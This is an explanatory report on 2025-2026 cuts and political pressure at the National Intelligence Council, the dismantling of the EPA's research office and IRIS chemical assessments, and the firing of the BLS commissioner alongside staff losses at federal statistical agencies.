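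The council lost about 20 people in June and July, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some were removed and others chose to leave, while Curlee and Feinberg say Pulte dismissed at least 21. The loss also weakened ODNI's earlier reason for closing the three centers, which was that the council would cover their subjects.

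On the day of Pulte's announcement, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the permanent director (Defense One, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*, 2026). Clayton took office on August 3. By late October he had removed a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, and sources told *The New York Times* that he wanted to return ODNI to its "traditional" functions, according to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (2026).

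By early November Clayton was asking some of the people who had been let go to come back. He started with detailees, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). They are the easiest to bring back because they still work in intelligence and know ODNI, but their home agencies have to release them.

*Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026), which the trade publication Intelligence Online ran on November 23, reported that the CIA was resisting requests to lend staff to the council and that Clayton was struggling to find analysts. It said that poor relations between the two organizations were still disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. The Miami Herald reported that the rift began when Gabbard formed a task force to root out politicization across the agencies. The director of national intelligence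 nominally oversees the CIA, but Pulte backed down in an argument with its director, John Ratcliffe, according to the television station KRDO.

In October Trump also put Clayton in charge of the White House's AI policy, which includes leading discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). This work may take up some of the time he needs to rebuild the council.

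### The case for a smaller office

Critics had called ODNI too large long before Trump's second term. Steven Cash, a former national security official who now leads a group critical of Trump, says ODNI was originally meant to be a very small office. He and others joked that the director would get a deputy, a conference table with 18 chairs and a good coffee machine, according to Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026). By 2020 ODNI had 1,700 to 2,000 staff, according to The Washington Times (2020).

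Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a cap of 650 full-time staff. He wanted to send most of the others back to their home agencies to do "real intelligence work" instead of "bureaucratic make-work," according to *Fifth round of layoffs at ODNI under acting director* (Suciu, 2026). The government would keep much of the expertise under this plan, because a China analyst who returns to the CIA can still study China, and may spend less time in coordination meetings.

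Some of the administration's critics accept part of this argument. Curlee and Feinberg call ODNI's impact modest at best and say its analytic standards mostly restated principles from a 1949 book. Senator Mark Warner and Himes, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, saw "room to consider responsible reductions" but opposed large cuts on top of the 2025 cuts. John Sipher, a former CIA station chief in Moscow, wants to dismantle ODNI, partly because he thinks it has become another place from which politicians can distort intelligence (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

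The agencies wrote joint estimates before ODNI existed, so the council does not need a parent office of 2,000 people. This is a good argument for cutting ODNI's other offices, but a poor one for removing the council's senior officers. The council depends on people from different agencies working together, which an analyst who returns to their home agency can no longer do.

The cuts also largely spared the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of ODNI that had grown most. Its staff doubled from about 500 to about 1,000 in the decade before 2020. In the summer of 2026 it was still ODNI's largest component, and officials said the recent cuts had not affected it significantly. If the center were still its 2020 size, Congress would have to shrink it or move it out of ODNI to meet Cotton's cap.

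### Losing people and losing the willingness to disagree

Critics fear that the firings have also made the remaining analysts less willing to disagree with their leaders. One of these critics is Julia Curlee, who spent 20 years as a CIA analyst and worked in Trump's White House until 2025. According to the summary of her essay on the politicization of intelligence, *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), firings and revoked security clearances are teaching analysts that "silence is the only job security." In August 2025 alone, Gabbard targeted the clearances of 37 people.

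The evidence that officials punished dissent is strongest for Collins and Langan-Riekhof. According to published accounts, Gabbard dismissed both leaders after the council kept a judgment that a senior aide had pressed it to change. The evidence is much weaker for the officers who left in 2026, because they left during a general reduction, some by choice, and the accounts do not link each departure to a particular judgment.

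Losing people is easier to measure and sometimes easier to reverse. Collins was one of the intelligence agencies' leading authorities on East Asia, and Langan-Riekhof was an expert on the Middle East. Because of a dispute about Venezuela, the council lost expertise on two other regions. Clayton could replace some of it by borrowing specialists from the CIA, if the CIA agreed.

Analysts can also become less willing to disagree even if no one leaves. Suppose an analyst believes a policy has a 30 percent chance of working. Under the directive, the term for that is "unlikely," but an analyst worried about more firings might write "roughly even chance." The president would then get a more favorable forecast, even though the council had the same number of staff and the estimate looked normal. A detailee who returns in 2027 could restore all the lost expertise and still be more cautious than before.

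Directive 203 gives analysts some protection by letting them take complaints about political pressure to an ombuds, who handles them confidentially and is supposed to operate independently. But the ombuds reports to the head of the ODNI division that also oversees the council. Curlee and Feinberg say that Pulte fired the head of that division soon after arriving, so even the person responsible for protecting the ombuds had little job security.

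The rule that analysts must explain changes from earlier judgments may be more useful, and AI tools could help enforce it. A language model could compare a draft with years of earlier estimates and flag each probability that changed without a stated reason. It could also catch small departures from the directive's terms, such as the April memo's use of "highly unlikely." Someone with enough authority would still have to ask the analysts why they had changed a judgment.

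Most estimates are classified, so the public cannot check whether analysts have become more cautious. The congressional intelligence committees could compare estimates from before and after May 2025. A fall in recorded dissents, or a series of unexplained shifts toward the president's position, would be much better evidence of this caution than the number of people who left.

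## The end of the EPA's research office

The EPA dismantled its main scientific arm, the Office of Research and Development, between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Hundreds of the office's roughly 1,500 staff left, and most of the others moved to different EPA offices. The reorganization changed who decides what the agency's scientists study and who judges how dangerous a chemical is.

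### Research kept apart from rule-writing

Four program offices write the EPA's rules on air, water, chemicals and land. The research office, which dated from the agency's founding in 1970, supplied much of the science. Its staff tracked pollutants through the environment, studied their toxicity and tested ways to clean them up. The office also had discretion over which projects to fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Proposed Reorganization of Its Office of Research and Development* (2025).

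The EPA kept research separate from its program offices partly because those offices concentrate on the next rule, while some hazards take decades to study. In a 1981 authorization act, Congress required the agency to spend 15 percent of its research money on long-term work, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026). The separation was also meant to shield research from officials who must defend a rule, or hope to avoid one, and may want the science to come out a certain way. ProPublica reported that the EPA kept its chemical assessment program away from the rule-writers to protect it from industry influence.

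The separation also had drawbacks. Over two decades, GAO and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, raised concerns about the office's research, including its isolation from the agency's scientific needs. The office was also not fully insulated from politics, since a political appointee ran it.

### How the agency calculates a safe dose

The chemical assessment program, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), began in 1985 as a database meant to make toxicity judgments consistent across the agency. Program offices wrote the first entries. In 1996 the EPA moved the work to the research office and added outside peer review and public comment. The program eventually assessed more than 500 chemicals, and state and foreign regulators also used its results.

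An IRIS assessment covers whether a chemical can harm people and how the harm changes with the dose. Program offices then estimate how much of the chemical people are exposed to and combine that with the assessment to estimate the risk. For many chemicals, the assessment's main product is a reference dose, roughly the amount a person can take in every day for life without appreciable harm. The table follows an imaginary chemical through the process, with invented numbers.

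| Step | Example | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Search the studies | 40 relevant papers out of 3,000 | Which kinds of evidence are relevant |
| Judge their quality | 6 papers are reliable enough | Which flaws disqualify a study |
| Choose the critical effect | Liver damage in rats | Which changes count as harm, and in whom |
| Fit a dose-response curve | Starting dose of 3 mg per kg of body weight a day | The shape of the curve, and how much harm is too much |
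| Apply uncertainty factors | 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 | The size of each factor |
| Publish a safe dose | 0.01 mg per kg a day | How to answer reviewers' objections |

The critical effect is usually the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose. To find the starting dose, scientists plot the share of rats with liver damage against the dose each group received. They might look for the dose that damages the livers of an extra 10 percent of the animals. Suppose the curve puts that dose at 4 mg. Because the experiment used a limited number of rats, the scientists take the lower end of the statistical range, 3 mg.

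The first factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. The factor of 3 covers a gap in the evidence, such as the lack of a lifetime study. The rest is arithmetic:

Reference dose = starting dose ÷ uncertainty factors = 3 ÷ 300 = 0.01 mg per kg a day

An adult weighing 70 kg could therefore take in 0.7 mg a day. But if the scientists chose a factor of 10 for the gap in the evidence, the reference dose would fall to 0.003 mg per kg. If they used lower birth weight as the critical effect, with a starting dose of 0.6 mg per kg and the original factors, it would be 0.002 mg per kg. So competent scientists could read the same papers and publish safe doses that differ fivefold. For chemicals that cause cancer, scientists usually estimate the added risk from each unit of exposure instead, and that estimate also depends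 heavily on the curve they choose.

A typical assessment takes years and involves dozens of scientists. For PFNA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals," the draft alone drew on five years of collecting and reviewing studies, according to ProPublica.

### The closure

In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked the new EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, to stop regulators from relying on IRIS assessments, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA’s Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. By March the administration had a plan to dissolve the whole research office and cut up to 75 percent of its staff, Eos reported, based on documents the House Science Committee had reviewed.

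On May 2 Zeldin presented a milder version, which would move scientists into the program offices and create an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions (OASES) to coordinate research. On July 18 EPA (2025) announced layoffs in the research office, and the agency told reporters that it was eliminating the office.

Senate appropriators wrote that they were "appalled" and called for an immediate halt to the reorganization (Reilly (2025)). House appropriators supported the reorganization. The Senate language was in a report accompanying a draft spending bill, so it did not yet bind the EPA, which went ahead. On September 22 EPA leaders showed staff the structure of the new office, OASES, which opened on October 19 as part of Zeldin's office. Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Chellie Pingree, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the EPA, had demanded that month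 that the agency suspend any pending layoffs (Merkley and Pingree (2025)).

The final spending law, enacted in January 2026, did not stop the closure. The House Appropriations Committee said one of the bill's achievements was rejecting provisions that would have halted such staffing changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), appropriators from both chambers acknowledged the reorganization in an accompanying statement and said they expected the EPA to keep meeting its legal obligations. Three weeks later, the EPA notified Congress that it was eliminating the research office.

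In April the EPA sent reassignment notices to the last 124 employees of its research office and told 35 of them to relocate, according to *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers* (Bogardus and Borst, 2026). Some staff suspected that the agency was using relocation to make them quit. The EPA said it was filling priority vacancies, and it later gave the number of employees told to relocate as 34.

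### Who left and who moved

The office had 1,540 positions in early 2025, according to *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs* (Daly, 2025). The EPA has not published a full account of where the office's staff went, but the available figures are enough for a rough one.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Took deferred resignation | 456 |
| Working in OASES | About 500 |
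| Received the final reassignments in April 2026 | 124 |
| Remainder: moved earlier, left another way or vacant posts | About 460 |

The count of resignations comes from *Where the ‘Fork’ took a bite out of EPA* (Bogardus, 2026). The remainder is an estimate, partly because some OASES staff came from other parts of the agency. Seventy-five researchers had moved to the air office alone by the end of July 2025. At least 30 percent of the research office's staff therefore left the EPA. The share is probably higher, because some employees retired or resigned by other routes and some of the last 124 may have refused to move.

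Despite the July 2025 announcement, the EPA says in *FACT CHECK* (2026) that it laid off no one from the office as part of the reorganization. It was responding to a *New York Times* article that said staff had been "laid off, reassigned or pressured to retire." Resignations and transfers may have made layoffs unnecessary.

Counting transferred scientists as retained expertise can be misleading. *How the Trump Administration Ended Independent Science at the E.P.A.* (Friedman, 2026) described a lung specialist whom the agency had reassigned to a finance office and an epidemiologist whose new job was issuing hazardous waste permits. These may be extreme cases. A water chemist who moves to the water office may use the same skills as before and see the results used in a rule sooner.

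### What became of IRIS

The program lost most of its staff before it formally lost its role. ProPublica identified 55 scientists who had worked on recent assessments. Only eight of them were still in the research office in 2025, according to one unnamed source, and the rest had moved or left.

In an April 27, 2026 memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi told program offices to make their own toxicity assessments and to review past decisions that had relied on IRIS (Fotouhi, 2026). The old IRIS assessments stay online with a disclaimer that the EPA does not necessarily intend them as regulatory limits. The agency told ProPublica that changing an existing limit still requires a process with public participation.

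Fotouhi's main scientific objection was that IRIS compounded cautious assumptions. He has a point, because multiplying several uncertainty factors, each large enough to cover nearly every case, can produce a margin far larger than anyone intended. His chief example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals' suppliers use to sterilize equipment. Critics had complained that the IRIS value for it was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body.

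That comparison is less damaging to the IRIS value than it sounds, because the value concerns the added cancer risk from breathing the gas, on top of what the body already produces. The EPA's own estimate of the exaggeration is also much smaller, since it found that two modeling choices had made the value up to five times too strict. Before joining the agency, Fotouhi represented Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide, according to ProPublica. The EPA says he has met all his ethics obligations.

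His organizational argument is stronger. The EPA's pesticide program already does its own complete risk assessments, and its industrial chemicals program often does too. Laws also differ in what they require the agency to determine, so one agency-wide value may fit none of them well. But with separate assessments, two offices could publish different safe doses for the same chemical, which is the problem the agency created IRIS to solve. The people choosing between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10 will also now work for the office that has to write, defend or repeal the rule.

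### The savings and the science

The EPA said its reorganization would save $748.8 million. That figure covers changes across the agency, which planned to shrink from 16,155 employees to 12,448. Only part of the savings can come from the research office, since Congress had provided $501.4 million for the agency's research programs in 2025 and many of the scientists are still on the payroll. Congress then kept the science and technology account, which pays for most of the research, almost level in 2026 at $744.2 million. But the staff-years it pays for were due to fall from 2,042 in 2025 to 1,174, according to EPA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and Congressional Justification* (2026). Some of that fall may reflect scientists whose new offices draw on other accounts.

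Supporters say the change puts scientists in touch with the people who use their work. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said it would reduce duplication and encourage early communication. The change addresses the old complaint about isolation, and Fotouhi wrote that reconciling IRIS values with particular laws had delayed some rules. When Babin asked Maureen Gwinn, the senior career scientist in OASES, at a June 2026 hearing whether science at the EPA had improved or declined, she said it was too early to tell.

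Gwinn also gave critics their best evidence that the EPA's research had lost independence. She had written a policy requiring that "appropriate political leadership" support the new office's scientific work, so that there would be "no surprises." According to Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026), she told the subcommittee that the policy was partly meant to make sure the research agreed with administration priorities, and that some projects had been delayed. Every administration influences what its agencies study, but it is more serious if officials can hold back a finished result because they dislike it.

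The PFNA assessment may be such a case. IRIS scientists finished it in April 2025, shortly before the EPA announced plans to rescind the drinking water limit for the chemical. A year later, the agency still had not released the assessment. The final version kept the draft's finding that PFNA lowers birth weight. The EPA said in 2025 that it would publish the assessment once it was final, but an internal document had already described it as "completed and ready to post." The timing is suspicious but does not prove why officials held the assessment back.

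Some long-term research continues. OASES still has a coastal science division, and the EPA says it is still working on forever chemicals. But there are signs of decline. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, counted 61 peer-reviewed studies by EPA scientists in roughly the first four months of 2026, a pace of about 180 a year, compared with 339 in 2024. Scott Franklin, the Florida Republican who chaired the June hearing, warned the agency against "stretching scientific capacity too thin" (Bogardus, 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*).

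### AI in chemical assessments

Neither the July 2025 announcement nor Fotouhi's memo mentions replacing the research staff with AI. But the EPA does use AI software in chemical assessments to screen papers for relevance and extract data from them. It has also explored using generative AI to judge the quality of studies, which is the subject of its *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in Chemical Risk Assessment*.

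The EPA is also investigating the use of AI to summarize and evaluate the studies it requires for pesticide applications, according to the National Law Review. A proposed "AI Chemist Assistant" would search for data on a chemical and closely related ones, and might save hundreds of staff hours per review (National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA to Use AI to Expedite Chemical Reviews*). It is unclear whether the EPA uses AI to analyze public comments on its rules.

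These tools could help with one of IRIS's weaknesses, its slowness, because much of the work is reading thousands of papers. Scientists can check an extracted number against the original paper, but they can't check an uncertainty factor this way. A model could suggest a factor that matches past decisions, but an official who thinks those decisions were too cautious would reject it because it matches them.

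*Proof‑of‑concept for using machine learning to facilitate data extraction*, an EPA study protocol, describes the search and screening tools as semi-automated, meaning people remain involved. According to the agency's AI strategy, software architects and IT specialists review staff ideas for new projects and help carry them out, with risks and costs in mind (EPA (2025)). They can judge whether a tool is secure and affordable, but a toxicologist is needed to notice that the tool has missed an important study. In the imaginary assessment, missing the paper on birth weight would make the published safe dose five times too high.

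## Federal statistical agencies and the firing of the BLS commissioner

President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), on August 1, 2025, hours after the agency reported weak job growth and lowered its figures for the previous two months. He said the figures were rigged but presented no evidence. BLS, like the other 12 principal statistical agencies, was already losing staff. It was also relying on weaker estimates to fill gaps in its inflation data.

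### Why BLS revises the jobs figure

Each month BLS asks about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, with some 622,000 worksites in total, how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th. BLS staff have only 9 to 16 days to collect the answers before they start work on the first estimate, which usually comes out on the first Friday of the following month, according to *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by BLS employees Manning and Mance.

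Some employers can't answer in time for the first estimate, for example because their pay period has not ended, so BLS accepts answers for another six weeks. It publishes a second estimate a month after the first, and a third a month after that. Every month, staff also recalculate the adjustment for seasonal swings, such as holiday hiring.

Corrections for new and closed businesses take longer. A business that has closed is unlikely to answer a survey, and BLS may not be able to confirm the closure before its deadline. New businesses take seven to nine months to appear in the tax records that BLS uses to choose its sample, and BLS needs at least a year to start getting answers from them. In the meantime, BLS estimates their jobs with a model. Once a year, it corrects its totals using the tax records, which cover nearly all employers.

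A small error in the total job count makes a large error in the monthly change. Employers had about 158.5 million people on their payrolls in August 2025, so an error of 0.1 percent is about 158,000 jobs, more than the economy adds in many months. The revisions of August 1, 2025 lowered job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000, which is 0.16 percent of the total but was enough to change the estimates for both months from ordinary growth to very weak growth.

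Revisions of that size are unusual. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) ranks them 28th largest among 482 jobs reports since 1985, and the average revision was about 79,000. Manning and Mance consider revision a strength because the later figures include more survey responses. Revision does improve the final figure, but the Federal Reserve and investors often have to act on the first one.

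### Missing prices in the inflation index

BLS collects about 100,000 prices a month for the Consumer Price Index, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index*. It sorts them into cells by type of item and area, such as bread in Philadelphia. When a store has closed or a product has disappeared, BLS fills in the missing price with an estimate based on other data, a method called imputation.

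When a price is missing, BLS prefers to estimate it from other prices in the same cell, which its web page *Imputation* calls home-cell imputation. Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) explains that if the cell has no usable prices, BLS uses different-cell imputation, which draws on prices for the same item in other areas or related items in the same area. As a last resort, BLS carries forward the most recent price it collected.

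Suppose that a loaf of bread cost $4.00 at a Philadelphia store last month and the price collector can't get this month's price. With invented price changes, the three methods give these results:

| Method | Source of the price change | Change | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home cell | Other bread prices in Philadelphia | +2.0% | $4.08 |
| Different cell | Bread prices in smaller cities nearby | +0.5% | $4.02 |
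| Carry-forward | None | 0% | $4.00 |

If the price of bread at that store rose by 2 percent, the different-cell estimate misses three-quarters of the increase. Errors like this partly cancel out across thousands of cells, unless prices consistently rise faster or slower in the areas with missing data than elsewhere.

Different-cell imputation accounted for 9 percent of the prices that BLS imputed in February 2025. The share rose to 32 percent in July and 36 percent in August, the highest in data going back to 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). These are shares of imputed prices only, so if BLS had imputed 15 percent of all prices in August, for example, different-cell estimates would have made up about 5 percent of all prices.

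The increase came as BLS was cutting price collection to match its resources. It stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, Provo, Utah, and Buffalo, New York, and said the reductions were meant to be temporary. Staff shortages are a likely cause of the increase, but the figures do not show how much of it came from falling response rates instead. The effect on the national index may be small. When empty cells became about twice as common between early 2020 and late 2022, filling them with national averages instead of data from nearby areas would have barely changed the index.

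Missing rents are a larger and older problem. Shelter is the biggest component of the index, and Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026) report in *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter* that about 40 percent of observations in the housing survey are now missing because of nonresponse. Nonresponse has risen since 2000. BLS fills in a missing rent from homes in the same rent tier, but the economists found that nonresponse also depends on other factors, which could bias the result. They tried methods that used building type and length of tenancy, and the resulting indexes were similar, so any bias may be modest.

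Bloom and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.1 percentage point in the whole index could still cost Social Security recipients or the Treasury about $1 billion.

### The October 2025 gap

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and BLS could not survey October's prices. Its imputation software first looks for similar items priced in the same month. It found none, so it carried forward September's prices for goods and services and April's rents, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. BLS did not publish an October inflation report.

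Staff could have estimated October's prices from recent trends instead, but BLS said it did not want to add "last minute, unvetted judgment" that people might see as manipulation. The president had recently accused the agency of rigging its figures. BLS also said that it had no time to rewrite and test its software, and that a change that large would have required public comment.

When most prices are rising, carrying old prices forward makes inflation look too low. The effect on rents lasted longest because BLS surveys a different group of homes each month and returns to each group six months later. It converts the six-month change in rent into a monthly one by taking the sixth root.

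Suppose rents rise steadily by 3 percent a year, or about 0.25 percent a month. BLS recorded no change in October, which left the rent index about 0.25 percent too low. When it returned to the same homes in April 2026, their rents had risen by 3 percent over 12 months, but the calculation still used the sixth root:

Monthly change for April = 1.03^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 0.5 percent

The April figure was therefore about twice the true monthly increase, and it made up for the increase missing from October. In this example, annual rent inflation was about a quarter of a point too low until March 2026. It will be too high by the same amount from November 2026 to March 2027, because BLS will compare new rents with index levels that were too low.

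The shutdown also left a permanent gap in the employment data. BLS planned to publish October's payroll figures along with November's, but October's unemployment rate "will never be known," according to New India Abroad's *US cancels release of CPI report for October because of government shutdown*. Businesses can look up old payrolls, but the unemployment rate comes from interviews about what people did in a particular week, and interviewers never asked about that week in October.

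The shutdown, not the staff cuts, caused the gap, although BLS said it lacked the resources to collect two months of prices in two weeks. The Census Bureau had also missed two months of interviews about household spending, which BLS uses to weight the index. In May 2026 BLS turned to two outside organizations for expert panels on how to handle the missing spending data. The government had closed BLS's own technical advisory committee the year before.

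### McEntarfer's firing and the search for a successor

Trump wrote on August 1, 2025 that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris. He said the latest numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and other Republicans look bad. He cited as support two times in 2024 when BLS had overstated job growth, by about 818,000 jobs and by 112,000.

BLS had announced both of those corrections itself, in August 2024 and on November 1, 2024, just before the election. An agency trying to help Harris would have had reason to delay them. Bloom and colleagues write that the administration has never presented evidence of incompetence or manipulated data at BLS. Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, is not a neutral party, but a Reuters report, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026), also found no evidence of manipulation.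 A false jobs figure would also be hard to keep up because tax records would eventually contradict it.

Trump would have had a better case if he had complained only about accuracy. An overstatement of 818,000 jobs, about half a percent of total employment, can mislead people who rely on the early figures. But much of the problem comes from late survey responses and slow tax records, which replacing the commissioner does not change. The jobs report of August 7, 2026 included the largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's firing.

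Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticized BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency in the meantime. Trump then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined BLS in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026, in a single vote on dozens of nominees.

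Matsumoto said he would be the only political appointee at BLS. He told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the agency would announce changes in advance and publish the research behind them. Groshen welcomed the choice because Matsumoto knew the agency and had no record of political writing.

Before firing McEntarfer, the administration had already removed the head of another statistical agency. On February 24, 2025, it put Peggy Carr, the commissioner of the National Center for Education Statistics, on leave without explanation, according to The Hechinger Report. Carr had worked at the Department of Education for more than 35 years.

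Officials have also gained more control over statisticians' jobs and methods. A June 2026 order made about 8,000 federal employees easier to fire, including some statisticians at the White House budget office and the chief of staff of the Economic Research Service. The administration has said about 50,000 employees could eventually lose the same protections, and Groshen fears the group will include people who produce official figures.

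In the same month, the Department of Commerce restricted how the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis may protect the people in their data. The agencies may still withhold figures or combine them into broader groups, but they may no longer add small random errors to hide individuals. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026) argue in *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association, that this order appears to undermine the agencies' legal authority to decide such questions. Some data users may prefer figures without added errors, but the law seems to leave that technical choice to the agencies' statisticians.

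### An estimate of what trust is worth

Bloom and colleagues used the firing to estimate the dollar value of trust in official statistics. In an event study, they compared an index of economic policy uncertainty just before and just after the firing. The index counts newspaper articles that contain terms related to such uncertainty.

The index averaged 251.2 in the week before August 1 and 378.0 in the week that began that day, a rise of 126.8 points. Other news could explain some of the rise. The economists used earlier jobs reports to estimate how much uncertainty large revisions usually cause, then subtracted that amount, which left a rise of 118.4 points.

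The remaining rise could still reflect other events, such as the resignation of Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, on the same day. Of 253 news articles from that week that mentioned uncertainty, 47 (18.6 percent) also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS, so the economists attributed that share of the remaining rise, or 22 points, to the firing.

To turn the 22 points into money, they used an earlier finding that a 90-point rise lasting a month reduces industrial production by 1.1 percent. They applied that percentage to the whole economy of $31.1 trillion and scaled it down to one week:

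Lost output = $31.1 trillion × 1.1% × (22 ÷ 90) × (12 ÷ 52) ≈ $19 billion

The BLS budget was $704 million in 2025. The economists round the loss to about $20 billion and the benefit to about $25 for every dollar of the budget. The loss would be $104 billion if the firing caused all of the 118.4-point rise, or $73 billion if only news about McEntarfer and Kugler is counted.

The study is good evidence that uncertainty rose when Trump fired McEntarfer. The dollar figure is much less certain:

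- An article that mentions BLS and uncertainty may be about the weak jobs report and not the firing, so 18.6 percent could be too high.
- Factory output usually swings more than the rest of the economy, so applying its decline to all of GDP probably exaggerates the loss.
- The newspaper index can fall within days even if businesses remain worried for months. In that case, a one-week estimate is too low.

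The figure of $25 per dollar compares the cost of damaging trust for a week with the agency's whole annual budget, so it does not mean that giving BLS another dollar would produce $25 of benefits. The economists call their estimate conservative because the public never lost all its trust in BLS and because they did not count the data's many other uses.

### Staff losses at the 13 agencies

Pierson and colleagues published the best available count of the agencies' staff in July 2026, and it was still the American Statistical Association's latest count in early December 2026. The association had announced its previous annual report on December 10, 2025, in *New Report Documents Challenges Facing Federal Statistical System, Offers Roadmap for Strengthening* (2025), when its estimates still relied largely on press accounts and former employees.

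| Agency | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Education Statistics | About 100 | 12 | −88% |
| Social Security's research and statistics office | 70 | 22 | −69% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −39.5% |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics* | 75 | 48 | −36% |
| Energy Information Administration* | 371 | 246 | −34% |
| Economic Research Service | 290 | 193 | −33% |
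| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20.5% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 451 | 368 | −18% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | Not published | Not published | −14% |

*Full-time equivalents from budget documents.

The other two agencies are the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics and the tax statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service. Both lost staff, but there are no public figures for either. All 11 agencies in the table lost a larger share of their staff than the federal civilian workforce as a whole, which shrank by a tenth in 2025. Budget documents, however, show a fall of only 10 percent at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, apparently because they give its staffing limit rather than the number of people who work there.

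With 12 employees, the education center is closer to starting over than the table suggests. The Department of Education dismissed all but three of the center's roughly 100 staff in March 2025. In August 2026 the nonprofit Agora Education Research contacted 91 former employees, and 71 responded. More than two-thirds of respondents said they had knowledge that at most two colleagues at the center shared. Half had spent over a decade on the data collection they knew best, according to *No One to Hand It To* (Grim, Snyder and Arora, 2026).

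The department gave them ten days before it put them on leave and disabled their accounts. They stopped working a median of 133 days before they officially left, and few had a successor to brief. The survey relies on people's opinions of their own importance, and several Agora employees had worked at the center and answered it themselves. But its 78 percent response rate is high, and the dates when people lost access are easier to trust than judgments about unique expertise.

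The American Statistical Association tracks 74 of the center's studies, projects and data tools. In July 2026, 13 were fully active, nine continued in a reduced form, and 25 were inactive, including studies of school crime, teachers and homeschooling. Most of the rest had already finished. The center still ran the main national test of students and its basic data collections on schools and colleges. It had less money to spend because the department and the White House budget office agreed to use only $154 million of the $315 million that Congress had provided for 2025.

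Seven agencies were hiring again by mid-2026, including the National Center for Education Statistics, BLS and the Census Bureau. BLS and the Census Bureau each advertised dozens of jobs that spring. Most of the BLS openings were entry-level, Reuters reported, so the new hires will not quickly replace the agency's experienced economists. The National Agricultural Statistics Service was advertising jobs in St. Louis while moving many of its Washington jobs there, and Pierson and colleagues expect it to lose more staff because of the move.

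Many senior jobs were also empty or filled temporarily. At most six of the 13 agencies had permanent heads on July 1, 2026, and 12 of the 36 leadership positions at BLS were vacant. In August, Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House Education and Workforce Committee, pressed for a hearing on the losses and vacancies, according to *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026).

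### Publishing on time with fewer people

Despite these losses, most of the agencies still publish their regular figures on time, and some have started new work. The Energy Information Administration lost a third of its staff and canceled several reports, but it began changing a survey of factories' energy use from every four years to every year. In 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis introduced new tools for studying trade and incomes, after ending regular production of four sets of accounts, including those on tourism and small business.

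BLS stopped publishing about 350 detailed indexes of producer prices in 2025. It also decided to publish state figures on job openings once a year instead of every month. Cuts like these can remove detail that state officials and industry analysts need, even if the headline numbers remain intact. In an early 2026 survey of more than 500 data users, 93 percent said changes in federal statistics had affected their work, and 54 percent called the effects major. Users who had lost something they needed may have been more likely to answer.

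Publishing on time is also weak evidence that the data are good, because mistakes may take months to come to light. In early 2026, the final estimate of the previous year's harvested corn area differed substantially from earlier estimates. Commentators blamed staff cuts, farmers' declining participation in surveys, changes in planting and the weather. Nobody has shown how much each contributed.

Some of the decline began long before Trump's second term. Adjusted for inflation, the BLS budget fell by 20.5 percent between 2009 and 2026, and about 85 percent of that fall came by 2024. Congress kept most agencies' budgets nearly level in 2026, although the administration had requested much larger cuts, including 58 percent for the education center.

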